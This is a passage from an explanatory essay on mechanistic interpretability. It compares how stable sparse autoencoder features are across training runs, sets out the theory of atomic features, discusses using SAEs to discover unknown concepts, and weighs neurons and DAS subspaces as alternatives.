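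Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents from different runs span similar subspaces, though their individual directions differ. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions describe a plane equally well, so each run learns a different set. If the same happens in real models, the reproducible unit in those regions is a subspace, which is also what DAS searches for.

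The amount of agreement depends heavily on the design of the SAE:

| SAE on GPT-2 | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable (%) | Unstable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.83 | 81 | 0.3 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62 | 3.4 |
| Top-k | 32 | 0.86 | 62 | 5.3 |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.89 | 52 | 9.8 |
| Top-k | 80 | 0.90 | 50 | 11.8 |

The ReLU design is the most stable here, and Paulo and Belrose also found it more stable than top-k, but it came last of seven designs on *SAEBench*'s RAVEL score. Although the models differ, this suggests that reproducible features are not necessarily the ones that pass causal tests.

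Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, they argue that consistency is achievable, and report an average cosine of 0.80 between matched latents for top-k SAEs on Pythia-160M. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because this figure is an average over all pairs rather than the share that pass a threshold, it uses only the decoder, and it comes from the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Common latents also matched much better than rare ones, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most frequent and 0.51 for the rarest. This is a problem for causal tests, because variables such as a carry are rare in ordinary text.

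Top-k SAEs were the most consistent design in their experiments, unlike in the table above. They note that many of their ReLU SAE's latents almost never fired, which lowered its average.

Benchmark scores are little help in deciding between dictionaries that disagree. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on 5, 50 and 500 million tokens. Only 2% of the features in the 5-million-token SAE strictly matched those in the largest run, and 29% did at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the largest run at 5 million tokens, and RAVEL scores did not rise steadily with more data. (Two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens would presumably disagree on many features as well, so the ceiling for these percentages is well below 100%.)

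Agreement between runs would not show that the model uses the features either. Principal component analysis gives the same components each time it is run on the same data, but they did no better than SAE features in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. A training objective can reliably produce directions that the model doesn't use. Stability is still better than descriptions at distinguishing a trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the feature descriptions could still score well, but the share of features that recurred across runs fell sharply.

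### The best case for one natural set

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, have the strongest argument that a natural set exists and that larger SAEs will find more of it. They start by assuming that every vector a model produces is a sum of at most *K* features from a list of *M*:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

The columns of *A* are the features' directions, and *z*(*x*) holds the features' strengths on input *x*, which are never negative and mostly zero. The paper also assumes that the directions are different enough that one can recover the strengths from the vector. It then proves that if the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than *K* active features. Any exact dictionary with a shorter list of features needs at least 2*K* active features on some inputs. Under these assumptions, the features are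 about as natural as they could be.

The theorem doesn't cover the coloured shapes, where nine latents needed fewer active features than six, because their features don't vary enough. It requires every combination of *K* features to occur, including red with blue, and their strengths to vary independently. The "blue square" latent works only because blue and square always occur at the same relative strength. If some inputs were strongly blue and only faintly square, no single direction could describe them all, and the SAE would again need separate latents for blue and square. Whether the theorem applies to a model therefore depends on how the model's features vary in practice. It seems plausible that it applies to concepts that come in degrees, but I'm less sure about binary variables such as a carry.

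For real SAEs, which are too small and only approximate the vectors, Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result. As an SAE grows, it should recover more of the true features, starting with the most common. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features certain to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. Their simulations recovered many more features than this guarantees.

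If models compute with features, the features in small SAEs should persist in larger ones. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger ones. SAEs of one size trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15% and usually about 1%.

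It also predicts that when an SAE loses a general feature by splitting it into narrower ones, a large enough SAE will recover it. The feature for words starting with "a" got worse as the SAE grew and then better again. But the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest. Peng and colleagues therefore suspect that too tight a limit on active latents is the main cause of splitting. Their explanation is a good reply to Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 SAEs had about 35 to 44 active latents per token at every dictionary size. It also agrees with *SAEBench*, where SAEs with hundreds of active latents had the best RAVEL scores.

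Top-k SAEs that allowed more active latents were less stable across seeds, both in the table above and in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. In the latter, larger dictionaries were also less stable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that scale brings SAEs closer to one natural set of features. One possible explanation is that larger SAEs share the common features but differ in the rarer ones they add.

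Another problem with scale is that latents in wider SAEs fire less reliably, on average, on texts like those that activate them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found this across seven SAE designs by having a language model write such texts and checking whether the latents fired. In an SAE with a million latents, 82 of the 1,347 latents with very good descriptions fired on at most half of the new texts. When these latents failed to fire on a text, people usually judged it "indistinguishable" from the originals. Swapping such a latent would often have no effect. The problem affects a small minority of well-described latents, but Tian and colleagues could test only about a fifth of the latents they sampled from that SAE, mostly because the rest fired too rarely or did not fire on shortened texts.

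I think the evidence for a partly shared core of common features is good, but the evidence for a complete natural set is much weaker. Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, so we don't know whether the persistent features would appear in the hidden vectors that causal tests use, or whether swapping them would work better than swapping the others. Gerasimov and colleagues assembled an SAE from the most reproducible features, but it was only competitive with an ordinary one on *SAEBench*. It would be more informative to restrict a learned mask to stable latents and check whether its score goes up.

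### Judging SAEs by what they discover

Other researchers care less about whether the features are natural than about whether they are useful. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained classifiers on Gemma-2-9B's hidden vectors and on the SAE's latents. The latents gave no advantage, even with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

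An SAE computes its latents from the hidden vector, so it can't add information, and we shouldn't expect it to help a classifier that has plenty of data. The result with few examples is more damaging. If one latent matched the concept, the classifier would only have to find that latent, which should take far fewer examples than fitting thousands of weights. After this study and the poor steering results in AxBench, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. This seems sensible for a laboratory that already knows what it wants to detect or change.

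Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that these tests leave out what SAEs are best at. (Kenny Peng is a lead author of both this paper and the theory of atomic features.) Probing and steering require the researcher to supply a concept, but SAEs can also be used to discover unknown ones. For example, a researcher can use them to study what makes people click on a headline without starting from a list of candidates.

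Rajiv Movva and colleagues did this with an SAE trained on text embeddings. They picked the latents that best predicted clicks, had a language model describe them, and treated the descriptions as hypotheses. This gave more statistically significant hypotheses than skipping the SAE or asking a language model for ideas, and raters found them more helpful. In another project, they used SAEs to find which properties of a chatbot's answers predict people's preferences in training data. Toxic answers often won, and answers emphasising environmental sustainability often lost.

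Unreliable latents do less harm when researchers use them to find hypotheses than when they use them for steering or detection. Researchers can test a hypothesis without the SAE by labeling the texts for the concept directly. In steering or detection, a latent that misses half the cases of its concept makes the final result worse.

The headline study's findings are about headlines. They don't depend on the embedding model using the latents in any computation, so they are no evidence that SAEs find a model's own features. A better example comes from Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who used transcoder-like networks to study how a language model works. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, they found a feature for "rabbit" active at the end of the first line, well before the model wrote that word at the end of the second. They confirmed with interventions that the model was planning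 its rhyme.

They also looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. They found features for sums of roughly 40 plus 50 and for a last digit of 5, which together give 95 without requiring a carry. They studied a different model from those in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, but the result fits Mueller and colleagues' suspicion that the carry was hard to find because the models add in some other way. DAS would not have revealed this alternative, since it only searches for the variable it is given.

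The discovery argument is open to reasonable objections. Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think the most important problems involve known concepts. I think the seed results also matter most for discovery. Someone searching for unknown risks with one SAE can't tell what an SAE trained with a second seed would have found, so failing to find a feature for some behaviour is weak evidence that the model lacks one. The split between known and unknown concepts isn't clean either, because SAE latents steer much better when researchers choose them by their effect on the output.

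### Neurons, and variables that are not single directions

One could also conclude that we don't need a learned dictionary. Neurons did at least as well as SAE features in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, and circuits of MLP neurons were close in size to SAE circuits. Neurons also avoid most of the problems described in this section. They are part of the model, so they don't depend on a seed or a dictionary size, and they leave no reconstruction error.

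The results strongly support using neurons as the default baseline. They give weaker support to the idea that neurons are the natural features, because the benchmark's masks could combine thousands of coordinates and many neurons in the circuits had no clear connection to the task.

Other researchers doubt that a direction is always the right unit. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that a group of SAE latents in GPT-2 represents the days of the week as a circle. Take an idealised version, in which day *d* has the position

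$$\big(\cos(2\pi d/7),\ \sin(2\pi d/7)\big)$$

No single direction represents the day of the week, because any one coordinate fails to distinguish some days or spaces them unevenly. DAS with two directions could swap the day perfectly. An SAE could describe the circle of days with seven latents, one for each day, or with fewer latents that each cover several days, and which of these it learns might depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose suggest this as a possible reason why runs disagree.

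A circle in a plane is therefore a problem for the idea of one direction per feature, but not for DAS. Variables that don't fit in any small subspace, such as those in an onion representation, would be a problem for both. It is hard to show that a model has such a variable, because a sufficiently flexible non-linear featurizer can get a perfect score even on an untrained model, as Sutter and colleagues showed. Researchers can then excuse any low score by saying that the variable is non-linear. Anyone who makes that claim should name the shape in advance, as one can for the days of the week, and test it on new inputs.

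### What each method asks of its user

DAS needs a hypothesis about the algorithm and pairs of inputs labelled with the outputs that the hypothesis predicts. The user has to fit DAS again for every variable, layer and token position. Each fit gives a subspace for the chosen variable and a score for how well swapping that subspace between inputs produces the predicted outputs.

Training an SAE requires no hypothesis or labels, but it commonly takes hundreds of millions of tokens for a single layer. Anyone can then use the same dictionary for any question about that layer, but they still have to work out which latents matter and whether their descriptions are right.

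A benchmark of known variables can only partly measure how useful an SAE is for discovery. It gives no credit for a latent that represents something important nobody had thought of, and that latent takes up a place in the dictionary that could have gone to a variable on the test. The low scores are still relevant to discovery, because an SAE that misses a known variable may well miss unknown ones too, but they don't measure how many useful, unexpected latents the SAE contains.

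The two methods could also work together. Lindsey and colleagues' features suggest an algorithm for addition with two internal variables, the rough size of the sum and its last digit. Once someone has specified exactly how these variables combine, researchers can use DAS to test the algorithm on the same models and sums on which the carry was tested. If it scored much higher than the carry, researchers would have used unsupervised features to find a better hypothesis than the benchmark's.
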